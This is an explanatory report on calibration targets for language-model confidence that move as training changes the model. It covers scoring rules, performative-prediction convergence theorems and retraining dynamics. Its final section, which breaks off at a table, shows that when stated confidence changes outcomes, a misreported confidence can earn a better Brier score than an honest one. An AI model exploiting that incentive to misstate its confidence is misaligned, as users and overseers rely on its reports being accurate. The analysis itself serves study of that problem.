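# Calibration targets that move as the model trained on them changes

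## What is a calibration target, and how can training move it?

A language model writes text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time and draws each token at random from a probability distribution, so the same question can produce different answers on different runs. Developers often want the model to state the probability that its answer is correct. This number is the model's stated confidence, written q. A model is calibrated when its stated confidence matches how often its answers are correct. For example, eight in ten of the answers it gives with a confidence of 0.8 are correct. A user can then tell which answers need checking, and software can pass the doubtful ones to a stronger model or a person.

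Most models are not perfectly calibrated, and further training can make their calibration worse. In reinforcement learning, a training program samples answers from the model, rewards the good ones and makes them more likely. In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B this way, rewarding only correct answers. Its average confidence on a set of competition mathematics problems rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98, and its overconfidence grew.

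Researchers train a model's confidence directly towards a number or distribution called the calibration target. A weather forecaster's target is whether it rains, which does not depend on the forecaster, but a language model's target usually comes from its own answers, so it can move as training changes those answers. This report is about what happens when the target moves as the model learns to match it.

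### Measuring calibration

The usual training signal is a proper scoring rule, a score whose expected value is best when the reported probability is the true one. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, use the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better. If the true probability of a correct answer is p, the expected Brier score is

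p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p).

The term (q − p)² is zero when q equals p, so honest reporting gives the best score. The term p(1 − p) depends only on how reliably the model answers, so changing q cannot reduce it. This argument assumes that p stays fixed while q varies, and later sections examine that assumption.

Two other measures separate properties that the Brier score combines. Expected calibration error (ECE) groups answers by stated confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, weighted by group size. AUROC is a common measure of discrimination, which is how well confidence ranks correct answers above wrong ones. It is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 means no discrimination, and 1 means perfect ranking.

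Suppose a model answers ten questions and gets five right. The table compares three ways in which it might state its confidence.

| Stated confidence | Brier score | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 on every answer | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 on every answer | 0.25 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.8 on five answers (four correct), 0.2 on the other five (one correct) | 0.16 | 0 | 0.80 |

If a model is right half the time, a constant confidence of 0.5 has a perfect ECE but doesn't help find the errors. *CALIBER* (Finlay, Kurien and colleagues, 2026) compared several training methods on mathematics problems, and one of them gave a 30-billion-parameter model an ECE of 0.023 with an AUROC of 0.508. The model was reporting something close to its average accuracy on every problem.

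### Three targets drawn from the model's own samples

Suppose a model answers an arithmetic question ten times, and the correct answer is 12. Five samples give 15, four give 12 and one gives 18. Three different calibration targets can be computed from these ten samples.

The success rate, written p, is the share of the model's answers that are correct, here 0.4. It is an expectation over everything the model might generate for the question, so a training program estimates it from a finite number of samples. Ma and colleagues prove that the estimate is unbiased and that its variance is inversely proportional to the number of samples. With ten samples and a true rate of 0.4, the standard error is about 0.15. Finlay and colleagues point out that the success rate describes the current model, not the intrinsic difficulty of the question. In *The Illusion of Certainty*, Zhang, Peng and colleagues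 (2026) consider a related problem in distillation, where a student model learns to imitate a teacher that has seen extra information, such as the solution. They argue that the teacher's success rate is the wrong target for the student, because the student will have to answer without that information.

Computing the success rate requires an answer key or some other check from outside the model, as Pres, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *Position*, but computing the agreement rate does not. The agreement rate is the share of samples that match the most common answer, here 0.5, and in this example the most common answer is wrong. *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2025) uses agreement rates as training targets, sampling ten answers per question and using a second model, GPT-4.1, to group short answers that differ only in wording.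 The agreement rate often tracks correctness, but *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) states that it measures how strongly the model favours an answer, not the probability that the answer is right. In *Uncertainty Distillation*, Hager, Mueller and colleagues (2025) draw 100 answers per question, merge equivalent ones, and use labelled data to fit a curve that converts each answer's frequency into an estimated probability of correctness.

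The full answer distribution keeps the probability of every answer, here 0.5 for 15, 0.4 for 12 and 0.1 for 18. Reporting it would show the user which other answers the model might have given. *SelfReflect* (2025) tests whether models can summarise their own answer distribution in words. Prompting, step-by-step reasoning and finetuning all failed to produce faithful summaries, but sampling several answers and showing them to the model helped.

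All three targets are averages over the model's own samples, so unlike a fixed label, they depend on the model. For example, training can change how often a model answers 12, but not whether 12 is correct.

Many methods train on the correctness of one sampled answer instead of an average success rate. Finlay and colleagues argue that single-answer correctness suits a confidence stated after the answer, when the model can take its own reasoning into account, while the success rate suits a confidence stated beforehand. The label of any particular answer is fixed, but the model still determines which answers receive labels. If it starts to reach 12 by sound reasoning where it used to guess, answers given with the same stated confidence will be correct at a different rate. The target therefore still moves, though less visibly than an average does.

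### One question followed through training

Now suppose that training improves the model's arithmetic. Ten new samples give 12 seven times, 15 twice and 18 once.

| Target | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| Agreement rate | 0.5 (on 15) | 0.7 (on 12) |
| Answer distribution | 15: 0.5; 12: 0.4; 18: 0.1 | 12: 0.7; 15: 0.2; 18: 0.1 |

At the start of training, the model's success rate was 0.4, so a stated confidence of 0.4 was exactly right. Its expected Brier score was 0.24, the lowest possible at that success rate. By the end, the success rate had risen to 0.7, so the same stated confidence was too low. Its expected score was now 0.30, compared with 0.21 for a stated confidence of 0.7.

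Shifts of roughly this size occur in real training. Damani and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. Rewarding only correctness raised its accuracy from 39.7% to 63.0%, so confidence labels collected before that run would have described a much weaker model. In *Confidence Before Answering*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) call confidence "policy-dependent" for this reason ("policy" is the reinforcement-learning term for the model's current way of responding), and they recompute the target from fresh samples during training. Damani and colleagues hypothesize that constantly having to readjust could make the learned confidence more robust.

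### Drift and performative feedback

In the arithmetic example, the target moved because the answers improved, and the confidence played no part. Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future*, call a change in the data intrinsic drift when its cause lies outside the predictor, as it does here, and performative drift when the predictions cause it. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) makes the same distinction between exogenous and endogenous shifts. For a model that predicts hospital readmissions, an ageing population is an exogenous shift, while hospitals cause an endogenous one when they act on the predictions and so change who returns.

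Performative prediction is the study of targets that move because of the model itself. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) describes this movement as a distribution shift in response to the deployment of a predictive model. The field's two main solution concepts are performative stability, where retraining leaves the model unchanged, and performative optimality, where no other model would do better on the data its own deployment would produce.

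The distinction between drift and performative feedback takes some care to apply to language models, because the same network produces both the answers and the predictions about them. It is more useful to count only the confidence report as the prediction, because if the whole network counts as the predictor, every change in the answers comes from the predictor and the distinction disappears. Drift is then improvement in the answers that would have happened without any confidence training. Only changes in the answers caused by confidence training are performative feedback in the strict sense. Drift requires fresh targets, but feedback is harder to handle because each correction to the confidence report can shift the value the report was meant to match.

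Telling the two apart requires an intervention. Gower-Winter and colleagues replace a model's predictions with an arbitrary pattern, flip the pattern at intervals, and test whether the incoming data change with it. The nearest equivalent for language models is a pair of training runs that differ only in whether the reward includes confidence. Damani and colleagues found accuracy of 62.1% with a Brier term in the reward and 63.0% without it. Finlay and colleagues found gaps of 0.9 and 1.6 percentage points between their method and correctness-only training. Ma and colleagues found a larger drop in accuracy: across five mathematics benchmarks, training with the reward of Damani and colleagues gave 4.3% lower accuracy than a method that matched ordinary training. Including confidence in the reward therefore seems to have a modest effect on average accuracy in these set-ups, though not always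 a negligible one. The average can also hide larger shifts in opposite directions on single questions, and confidence has to match the success rate on each question.

### How confidence training changes the answers

The most general route is through the model's weights, which produce both the confidence and the answer, so an update aimed at one can alter the other. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) finetuned models on records of their own measured behaviour, such as how often they abandon a correct answer when a user pushes back. The models got better at predicting the behaviour they had trained on, but the training also changed that behaviour, so their predictions partly described the models as they were before finetuning. Most of these tests concern conduct rather than correctness, but a calibration target can move in the same way.

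After Hager and colleagues finetuned Llama-3.2-3B on confidence targets taken from its original version, it answered 53.2% of questions correctly on the general-knowledge test MMLU, compared with 61.3% for the untuned model when simply prompted for a confidence. For Ministral-8B, accuracy was 60.1% with finetuning and 63.7% without. The finetuning examples contained answers as well as confidences, so the drop can't be attributed to the confidence targets alone. In *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) found that their confidence training disturbed the model much less, changing its output mainly at the confidence tokens and leaving its internal representations largely intact. Shared weights make feedback possible, but its size depends on the training method and has to be measured.

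A second route is possible when the model writes its confidence before its answer, as in the method of Li and colleagues, because the stated confidence becomes part of the input to the answer. In *Self-Aware Knowledge Probing*, Kissling, Merdjanovska and Akbik (2026) inserted expressions of confidence, some in words and some as percentages, into factual statements and compared the probabilities that models gave to the true and false versions. Expressions of doubt had little effect on smaller models, while the internal confidence of larger models began to follow the wording. This shows that a larger model's probabilities can respond to a stated confidence, but because the researchers supplied the phrases, it doesn't show whether confidence training changes answers in this way. Merely asking for a confidence seems to have little effect. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large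 Language Models* (2026) reports that accuracy on eight tasks was unchanged by the request, though the internal probabilities of base models, which have had no instruction training, shifted slightly.

If a model estimates its chance of success before attempting a task, the estimate could affect the result. A low estimate might lead to a half-hearted attempt, which would make the estimate accurate, or to more careful work, which would make it too low.

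The reward can also link the two. Damani and colleagues give each response one reward, 1 for a correct answer or 0 for a wrong one, minus the Brier score of its confidence. They train with GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), which samples a group of responses to the same question and compares each reward with the group's average. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) explains that standard GRPO gives every token of a response the same credit. Consider four responses, one correct and one wrong with confidence 0.9, and one correct and one wrong with confidence 0.1. If the reward measures only correctness, both correct responses score 0.5 above the average. With the Brier term, the correct response with confidence 0.9 scores 0.90 above the average, and the one with confidence 0.1 scores only 0.10 above it. The low confidence therefore greatly reduces the reinforcement that the second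 response's reasoning and answer receive. Guo and colleagues use an algebraically identical reward and say that it reweights whole reasoning paths. In their experiment, accuracy rose only from 0.345 to 0.358, while ECE fell from 0.383 to 0.049.

Li et al. and Ma et al. cut this link by giving the confidence tokens and the answer tokens separate rewards. The same parameters still produce both, and in Li et al.'s method the model still writes its confidence before its answer.

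*Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) is the extreme case because its method has no separate confidence report. It derives confidence from the model's answer distribution and trains that distribution until the derived confidence is calibrated. Confidence can change only if the answer distribution changes, so the method works entirely through the feedback between calibration training and the model's answers.

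### The case without feedback

Training can't move the target in any of these ways when the answering model is frozen and a separate predictor learns to estimate its correctness. Damani and colleagues include such predictors as baselines. One is a second language model that reads the question and the answer, and another is a linear probe, a small classifier that reads the first model's internal activations. Neither can change an answer, so accuracy is 63.0% with both. The second language model reached an ECE of 0.07 to 0.09 on the training task, depending on its loss function, compared with 0.03 for the model trained on answers and confidence together.

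When a separate predictor is trained on a frozen model's answers, the target is fixed and the ordinary theory of proper scoring rules applies. This approach requires either training and running a second model or using a probe that may transfer poorly. Li and colleagues found that separate predictors trained on mathematics often lost their calibration on code and factual questions. The target also stays fixed only while the answering model is frozen. If developers train that model further, its answers drift and the predictor's labels go out of date. If they use the predictor's scores to reward the model's answers, they reintroduce feedback between the predictor and its target.

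## When does retraining on a moving target converge?

If confidence training changes how often a model is right, the confidence labels used in training are out of date as soon as it ends. Developers can sample new answers, compute new labels and train again, but each new round can also change the success rate. Over repeated rounds, the model's confidence might settle at a level that matches the success rate it produces, oscillate indefinitely, or run to an extreme.

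In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) proved conditions under which retraining on a moving target converges. Their opening example is a bank that charges applicants more interest if their predicted risk of default is high. The higher rate makes default more likely, so the current model's predictions affect the data used to train the next one.

### Retraining, stability and optimality

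Let θ stand for a model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The distribution map D assigns to each θ the distribution of data, D(θ), that appears once the model with those parameters is in use. A loss ℓ(z; θ) measures the model's error on a data point z. The performative risk is the model's average loss on the data it brings about:

PR(θ) = E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z drawn from D(θ).

Changing θ alters both the predictions and the data that test them. Retraining, also called repeated risk minimization, deals with these effects in turn. It collects data from the current model θₜ, holds that data fixed, and finds the best fit to it:

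θₜ₊₁ = the θ that minimizes E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z drawn from D(θₜ).

A performatively stable model is a fixed point of this step, and a performatively optimal one minimizes PR(θ). *Dissecting Performative Prediction* points out that stability is much easier to check. Checking stability requires only the data that the model itself produces, while checking optimality requires comparing the model with every other model, each evaluated on the data it would produce.

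Perdomo and colleagues use a biased coin to show that the stable and optimal predictors can differ. The coin has a visible feature x, either +1 or −1, and the predictor predicts heads with probability 0.5 + θx. The true probability depends on both x and the prediction. With one choice of constants, it is 0.5 + 0.2x + 0.25θx. The stable θ is then about 0.27, so when x is +1, the predicted probability is 0.77 and the coin lands heads 77% of the time. The optimal θ is 0.4, which gives a predicted probability of 0.9 when the true one is 0.8. The optimal predictor has the lower squared error (0.170 against 0.179) because its exaggerated predictions make the coin more predictable. A developer who wants calibrated confidence should therefore look for the stable point.

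### The one-dimensional case

The simplest moving target is the success rate on one question, when that rate depends on the stated confidence q in a straight line, a + bq. The constant a is the part of the target that ignores the report. The slope b is the feedback strength, the amount by which the target moves when the report moves by one unit. If the success rate stays at its current value while training minimizes the Brier score, the best report is that success rate. Each round of retraining therefore performs the update

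qₜ₊₁ = a + bqₜ.

Unless b is 1, the update leaves exactly one value unchanged, q* = a/(1 − b). Subtracting q* from both sides of the update gives qₜ₊₁ − q* = b(qₜ − q*), so each round multiplies the difference from q* by b. The table shows four cases.

| a | b | Successive values of q | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.9, 0.65, 0.525, 0.4625, … | Converges to 0.4 |
| 1 | −1 | 0.9, 0.1, 0.9, 0.1, … | Alternates for ever |
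| 0 | 1 | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, … | Every value is fixed |
| −0.25 | 1.5 | 0.6, 0.65, 0.725, 0.8375, 1, … | Moves away from 0.5, to 0 or 1 |

With b = 0.5, the gap to the stable value halves each round, so retraining converges to 0.4 from any starting value. With b = −1, the feedback is self-negating, as it would be if high confidence led to careless work. The stable value is 0.5, but retraining never reaches it unless it starts there. For b between −1 and 0, the confidence still alternates between too high and too low, but the swings shrink and it converges.

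With a = 0 and b = 1, the success rate equals the reported confidence at every value, so the final confidence depends only on where training began. With b = 1.5, training moves confidence away from the stable value of 0.5. Confidence that starts at 0.6 rises until the target exceeds 1, and clipping then holds it at 1. Confidence that starts at 0.4 falls to 0 in the same way. The report equals the clipped target at 0 and 1, so these values are also stable.

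It is unclear which row best describes language models. The comparisons of training runs with and without a confidence reward don't measure b, because they didn't test how the success rate changes when the stated confidence is set to different levels.

### The convergence theorem

Real models have many parameters and answer many questions, and the target may not respond linearly to changes in the model. The theorem of Perdomo and colleagues covers this general case under three conditions. Papers in this field use β for both the smoothness of a loss and feedback strength, so below, L is the smoothness and b is still the feedback strength.

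**Limited sensitivity.** Moving the parameters by a distance d moves the data distribution by at most εd. Perdomo and colleagues measure this movement with the earth mover's distance, the smallest average distance that probability must be shifted to turn one distribution into the other. For an outcome that is either 0 or 1, this is the difference between the two success rates, so in the one-dimensional case ε is the absolute value of b.

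**Smoothness** means that the gradient of the loss (its slope in each direction) changes at most L times as fast as the data or the parameters do. This rules out kinks, where a slight change in the data could reverse the slope.

**Strong convexity** means that the loss curves upward in every direction at a rate of at least γ, so it has a single lowest point and its slope grows steadily with distance from that point.

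Write G(θ) for the model that one round of retraining produces from θ. Under these conditions, for any two models θ and θ′,

‖G(θ) − G(θ′)‖ ≤ (εL/γ) ‖θ − θ′‖.

If the contraction factor ρ = εL/γ is below 1, there is exactly one stable model, and each round of retraining multiplies the distance to it by at most ρ. With ρ = 0.5, ten rounds cut the distance by a factor of about a thousand. With ρ = 0.9, the same reduction can take 66 rounds.

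The proof starts with two models a distance d apart. Because sensitivity is limited, the data distributions they produce are within εd of each other. By smoothness, the slopes of the two average-loss surfaces then differ by at most Lεd at every point. One surface's slope is zero at its own minimum, so the other surface's slope there is at most Lεd. By strong convexity, a surface's slope grows by at least γ for each unit of distance from its minimum. The two minima, which are the two retrained models, are therefore at most Lεd/γ apart.

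For squared loss, L and γ are equal because the slope changes equally fast with the outcome and with the prediction. The contraction factor for a single confidence is therefore |b|, so the theorem gives the same threshold as the table.

### What happens when a condition fails

Perdomo and colleagues show by example that retraining can fail to converge when any one of the conditions is missing. Without strong convexity, even the weakest feedback can prevent convergence. Suppose the loss is Lyθ, with θ between −1 and 1, and the outcome y is εθ, where L and ε are positive. If θ starts positive, y is positive, so retraining moves θ to −1. That makes y negative, so the next retraining moves θ to 1. Retraining keeps alternating between these extremes however small ε is, although there is a stable point at 0. A strongly convex loss with a kink produces a similar alternation.

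Even with squared loss, retraining can fail to converge simply because the outcome is too sensitive to the prediction. If the outcome is 1 + εθ, where θ is the current prediction, and ε is 1, each round adds 1 to the prediction and no stable point exists. If ε is greater than 1, the prediction diverges unless it starts at the stable point.

In another of their examples, the target jumps at one half. The outcome is 1 if the prediction is below one half and 0 otherwise, so retraining alternates between predicting 0 and 1, and no prediction is stable. Confidence training could have this form if a model checked its work only when its stated confidence fell below a threshold. The model would then be right whenever its confidence was below the threshold and wrong otherwise.

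These examples show that the theorem needs each of its conditions, but retraining may still converge when one of them fails. Perdomo and colleagues also tested a version of retraining that takes one gradient step per round, in a simulation where loan applicants adjust their records to suit the bank's model. It converged at low sensitivities, even though none of the settings they tested met the condition under which they had proved that it converges.

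### How far the stable point is from the best one

A stable model may not have the lowest performative risk, but Perdomo and colleagues bound how far it can be from a model that does. If the loss changes by at most K times any change in the data, every stable point lies within 2Kε/γ of every optimum. The two are therefore close when feedback is weak (small ε) and the loss is strongly curved (large γ).

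The bound can be too loose to help. For the Brier score on a single question it is |b|, so a feedback strength of 0.5 allows a gap of half the probability scale. Finding the optimum directly is also harder than retraining. Perdomo and colleagues show that the performative risk can curve downward even when the loss and the distribution map satisfy all the conditions of their theorem, so gradient descent on that risk may not reach the best model.

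### Small steps and noisy targets

Language-model training usually takes a small step between rounds of sampling rather than refitting the model completely. Mendler-Dünner, Perdomo and colleagues (2020) analyse this version in *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction*. Each update uses a blocked gradient, which ignores how the parameters affect the data. They prove that such steps converge when ε is below γ/L, given a suitable step size. At or above that threshold, the steps fail to converge on some problems, whatever step sizes are chosen.

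In the one-dimensional case, small steps correct overshooting, but they only slow the divergence when the target reinforces the report. If each update moves the confidence a fraction s of the way to the current target, it multiplies the distance from q* by 1 − s(1 − b). When b is −1, a half step lands exactly on 0.5, and smaller steps approach it gradually. When b is 1.5, the factor is 1 + 0.5s, so every positive step moves the confidence farther from q*.

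Mendler-Dünner and colleagues also compare deploying the new model after every update with deploying it only after several updates. In their experiments, immediate deployment generally worked better when feedback was weak, and waiting worked better when feedback was strong.

Targets estimated from samples add noise to each round. In *The Reflexivity Threshold* (2026), which studies several models that affect one another's data, an error of at most η per round leaves the process within η/(1 − ρ) of the stable point in the long run. An error of 0.05 per round can therefore leave the process up to 0.1 from the stable point when ρ is 0.5, and up to 0.5 away when ρ is 0.9. Random errors accumulate less because they partly cancel. If a confidence target has a standard error of 0.15, as with ten sampled answers, the one-dimensional update eventually fluctuates around its stable value with a standard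 deviation of about 0.17 for b = 0.5 and 0.34 for b = 0.9.

Averaging reduces the noise. *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium* (2026) analyses a procedure that averages only the models produced after a short stabilization period, because earlier ones still depend too much on the starting point. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) proves that retraining repeatedly and then choosing at random among the resulting models can reach stability from finite samples, with no assumption about the distribution map. The loss must still be strongly convex. The guarantee applies to the random mixture, so a user could receive different confidences for the same answer depending on which model the procedure chose.

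### From parameters to predictions

Neural networks break the condition of strong convexity. A strongly convex loss has one minimum, and its value halfway between two points is always below the average of its values at those points. Suppose a tiny network outputs the product of two weights, w₁w₂, and is trained to output 1. The weights (1, 1) and (−1, −1) both fit perfectly, but the point halfway between them, (0, 0), outputs 0 and so has a higher loss. Large networks have many such equivalent weight settings, because swapping two hidden units along with their connections leaves every output unchanged.

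The loss is usually much better behaved as a function of the prediction than as a function of the parameters. The squared error (q − y)², for example, is strongly convex in q, whatever network produced q. Mofakhami, Mitliagkas and Gidel (2023), in *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks*, therefore state their conditions in terms of predictions. They assume that the data depends on the model only through its predictions, so two networks with identical outputs produce identical data. This assumption fits stated confidence, at least when the stated confidence itself is what affects the data. It fits less well when the target moves because the same weights produce both the confidences and the answers, since two models could state the same confidences and still give different answers.

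Dropping convexity in the parameters requires a stricter limit on feedback. Mofakhami and colleagues measure changes in the data with the χ² divergence, which squares the difference between two probabilities and divides by one of them. It becomes infinite if one model produces outcomes that another model makes impossible. Their contraction factor is √(Cε)M/γ, where ε is now the sensitivity under this measure, M is the steepest slope of the loss with respect to the prediction, and C limits how far the model can change the mix of inputs. Retraining converges to a single stable set of predictions if this factor is below 1 and the class of available predictors is convex, meaning that it contains the average of any two of its members.

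Networks of a fixed size generally don't form a convex class, because averaging the outputs of two networks can give a function that no network of that size computes. The conference version of the paper omitted the convexity requirement, and Mofakhami and colleagues later added an erratum pointing to a corrected theorem. For a class that isn't convex, the corrected theorem covers squared error and requires twice the original factor to be below 1. Retraining then comes within some distance of the stable predictions, and that distance shrinks as the network becomes better at approximating the ideal predictor. Each round must still find the best available network, which ordinary gradient training does not guarantee.

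The stricter limit makes a large difference for confidence. If success rates and stated confidences both stay between 0.1 and 0.9, and the mix of questions doesn't change, then Mofakhami and colleagues' factor for the update a + bq is 3|b|. Their theorem therefore guarantees convergence only when |b| is below 1/3, or below 1/6 if the class isn't convex, although the update converges whenever |b| is below 1. If success rates can reach 0 or 1, the divergence is unbounded and the theorem gives no guarantee.

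Replacing the χ² divergence with the earth mover's distance would loosen the limit but invalidate the theorem. Mofakhami and colleagues give an example in which, with that distance, retraining alternates between two models at any level of sensitivity.

They also tested the theory on credit-scoring data, using a two-layer network with six hidden units. Rejected applicants replaced some of their features with those of other applicants, and raising the floor on the rejection probability weakened this feedback. Their theorem guarantees approximate convergence for floors above 0.67, and the networks converged at 0.7 and 0.9, including versions with 8, 16 and 32 hidden units. This is evidence that the theory describes small networks with simulated feedback, but it extends to a language model with billions of parameters only by analogy.

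### Tight rates and older data

Khorsandi, Gupta and colleagues (2024) show in *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* that a better proof could do little to relax these limits. They first remove the constant C from the result of Mofakhami and colleagues by measuring changes in prediction on the data that the current model produces. They then construct problems on which retraining converges no faster than the revised factor allows, and does not converge at all when that factor exceeds 1. They prove a matching result for the factor εL/γ of Perdomo and colleagues. Faster convergence therefore needs extra assumptions or a different procedure.

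Khorsandi and colleagues propose training on data from earlier rounds as well as the latest one. Averaging the last two datasets raises the limit on the contraction factor from 1 to about 1.155, if the model barely changes the mix of inputs. Other mixtures of past data could do better, but they prove that in the worst case no mixture can reduce Perdomo and colleagues' factor by more than half. In their credit-scoring simulation, using two datasets instead of one nearly halved the change in loss caused by the model's own influence, and adding more brought smaller gains.

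In the one-dimensional case, including older data can reduce swings. With a = 1 and b = −1, ordinary retraining alternates between 0.9 and 0.1. If each round instead uses the average target from the last two rounds, the sequence continues 0.5, 0.7, 0.4, 0.45, 0.575 and converges to 0.5. With b = 1.5, the confidence still moves away from its stable value, but more slowly. Khorsandi and colleagues show that their procedure for mixing in old data has the same stable points as ordinary retraining, so it cannot create a new one.

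### Strong feedback and the stable signal

None of these methods handles a target that strongly reinforces the report. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026) notes that the original analysis leaves out the case where the contraction factor is far above 1. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, addresses this case by assuming that some part of the target, which he calls the stable signal, does not depend on the model. In confidence training, the stable signal corresponds to an external anchor, such as the share of answers the model would get right regardless of the confidence it reported.

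Hardt's basic model applies the one-dimensional update to every input at once. For an input x, the average outcome is a(x) + bq(x), where a(x) is the stable signal. The model may also change how often each input appears, as long as every input still appears. This doesn't affect the result, because the best prediction for an input doesn't depend on how common the input is.

Hardt then adds a penalty λq² to the squared loss, a standard technique called regularization. It normally prevents a model from fitting accidental patterns in its training data, but here it weakens the feedback. The update becomes

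qₜ₊₁(x) = (a(x) + bqₜ(x)) / (1 + λ).

Retraining converges from every starting point if and only if |b| is below 1 + λ, and its limit is a(x)/(1 + λ − b). A large enough penalty λ therefore makes retraining converge under feedback of any strength. For example, with b = 1.5 and λ = 1, each round multiplies the distance from the limit by 0.75.

The same argument works when the feedback strength differs between inputs or changes over time, as long as it always stays below 1 + λ by some margin. The influence of the starting point then fades with retraining, which converges if the signal and the feedback settle. This also covers drift in the model's answers. Suppose b is 0.5, there is no penalty, and a rises from 0.2 to 0.35 and stays there. The stable confidence rises from 0.4 to 0.7, and successive rounds of retraining move the model's confidence from 0.4 to 0.55, 0.625 and 0.6625.

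Hardt also allows the prediction for one input to affect the outcome for another, which matters for a language model because all its answers share the same weights. The coefficients then form a matrix B, and with finitely many inputs and no penalty, retraining converges from every starting point exactly when all eigenvalues of B are smaller than 1 in absolute value. Suppose confidence on each of two questions has no effect on that question's success rate but changes the other's with a coefficient of 1.2. The eigenvalues are 1.2 and −1.2, so retraining diverges, even though varying the confidence on one question and measuring only that question's success rate would show no feedback.

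A linear response can also push a success rate below 0 or above 1, so Hardt gives a version in log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p). If the log-odds of success depend linearly on the model's stated log-odds, retraining with the usual logarithmic loss follows the same update, and the probabilities stay between 0 and 1. Feedback above 1 still drives them towards 0 or 1.

### Why the right direction is not enough

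Normalization, which rescales all the predictions to a fixed overall size after each round, can also control strong feedback. It preserves only the direction of the predictions, meaning their proportions to one another. If the stable signal has size a and the feedback has strength b ≥ 0, Hardt proves that each round multiplies the tangent of half the angle between the predictions and the signal by at most b/(a + b), unless the predictions start exactly opposite to the signal. Even if the feedback is nine times as strong as the signal, the factor is 0.9, and a starting angle of 90 degrees falls to about 11 degrees or less after 22 rounds. Hardt extends the idea to language models trained on a mixture of human and generated text.

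Hardt describes the convergence as "directional, not absolute". That is enough for a video platform that only needs to rank its videos, but a stated confidence has to be right in absolute terms. Normalization discards the overall level of confidence in every round, so this method can't recover whether the model is right 40% or 80% of the time.

The penalty also distorts the level of confidence. At the limit of Hardt's regularized update, the actual success rate is 1 + λ times the stated confidence. With b = 1.5 and λ = 1 again, and two questions whose stable signals are 0.1 and 0.2, retraining settles on confidences of 0.2 and 0.4, while the success rates are 0.4 and 0.8. The model ranks the questions correctly but states half the success rate on both. At this feedback strength, any penalty large enough for convergence makes the success rate more than 1.5 times the stated confidence, and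 a larger penalty increases this ratio. Shrinking predictions towards zero is also a strange default for a probability, since a confidence of 0 means the answer is certainly wrong.

Hardt's formulas convert the regularized limit into the stable point of the original loss if b is known and isn't 1. He also shows how to estimate b from two successive updates. The conversion can restore calibration when b is below 1. With a = 0.2, b = 0.5 and λ = 0.5, the regularized limit is 0.2, and the conversion gives 0.4, the stable value from the first row of the table. But for the two questions with b = 1.5, the conversion gives −0.2 and −0.4, which aren't probabilities. The straight-line model has no calibrated confidence between 0 and 1 for these questions.

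Doubling the stated confidences works only if the model keeps using 0.2 and 0.4 internally and the doubled figures go to users or software that can't influence its answers. If the doubled figures entered the feedback, raising the first question's confidence from 0.2 to 0.4 would raise its success rate from 0.4 to 0.7, and raising the confidence to 0.7 would push the success rate to its ceiling.

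## Is honest confidence still the best-scoring confidence when it changes the outcome?

The argument that the Brier score rewards honesty assumes that the success rate p stays fixed as the stated confidence q varies. It fails if q changes p. Retraining may still settle on a confidence that matches the success rate it produces, but a less accurate confidence can get a better score.

Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) studied this conflict in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*. They imagine an expert, human or AI, who knows how each possible forecast would affect the outcome and chooses the forecast with the best expected score. A forecast is honest if it equals the probability the expert assigns to the outcome after making it, so honest forecasts are fixed points. If the score is strictly proper, meaning that only the true probability optimizes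 it when forecasts don't affect the outcome, the honest forecasts are exactly the performatively stable ones. The best-scoring forecast is the performatively optimal one.

### A worked example

Suppose a model's success rate on a question is p = 0.1 + 0.5q, where q is the confidence it reports. The only honest report is 0.2, because that is the only value of q that equals the resulting success rate. Its expected Brier score is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. If the model reports 0 instead, its success rate falls to 0.1. The report is wrong by 0.1, which adds 0.01 to the expected score, but the outcome is easier to predict, so the p(1 − p) term drops from 0.16 to 0.09. The total is 0.10, which is better than the honest report's 0.16 because lower Brier scores are better.

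The size of this incentive follows from the formula for the expected Brier score, which simplifies to

L(q) = (q − p)² + p(1 − p) = q² − 2qp + p.

Since p depends on q, the slope is

dL/dq = 2(q − p) + (dp/dq)(1 − 2q).

When the report is honest, q equals p, so the first term is zero. With linear feedback, p = a + bq, the remaining slope is b(1 − 2q). In the example, this slope is 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3, so the score improves as the report drops below 0.2.

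Whether b is positive or negative, this slope favours reports that move the success rate away from one half, making the outcome more predictable. If b is positive, it favours lower reports when the honest one is below one half and higher reports when it is above, and the success rate moves in the same direction as the report. If b is negative, it favours the opposite changes, but the success rate then moves in the opposite direction to the report.

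| Honest report | b | Best-scoring report | Success rate it produces | Score of honest report | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.160 | 0.100 |
| 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.23 | 0.29 | 0.210 | 0.207 |
| 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.77 | 0.71 | 0.210 | 0.207 |
| 0.4 | −0.5 | 0.425 | 0.39 | 0.240 | 0.239 |
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 0 or 1 | 0.10 or 0.90 | 0.250 | 0.100 |

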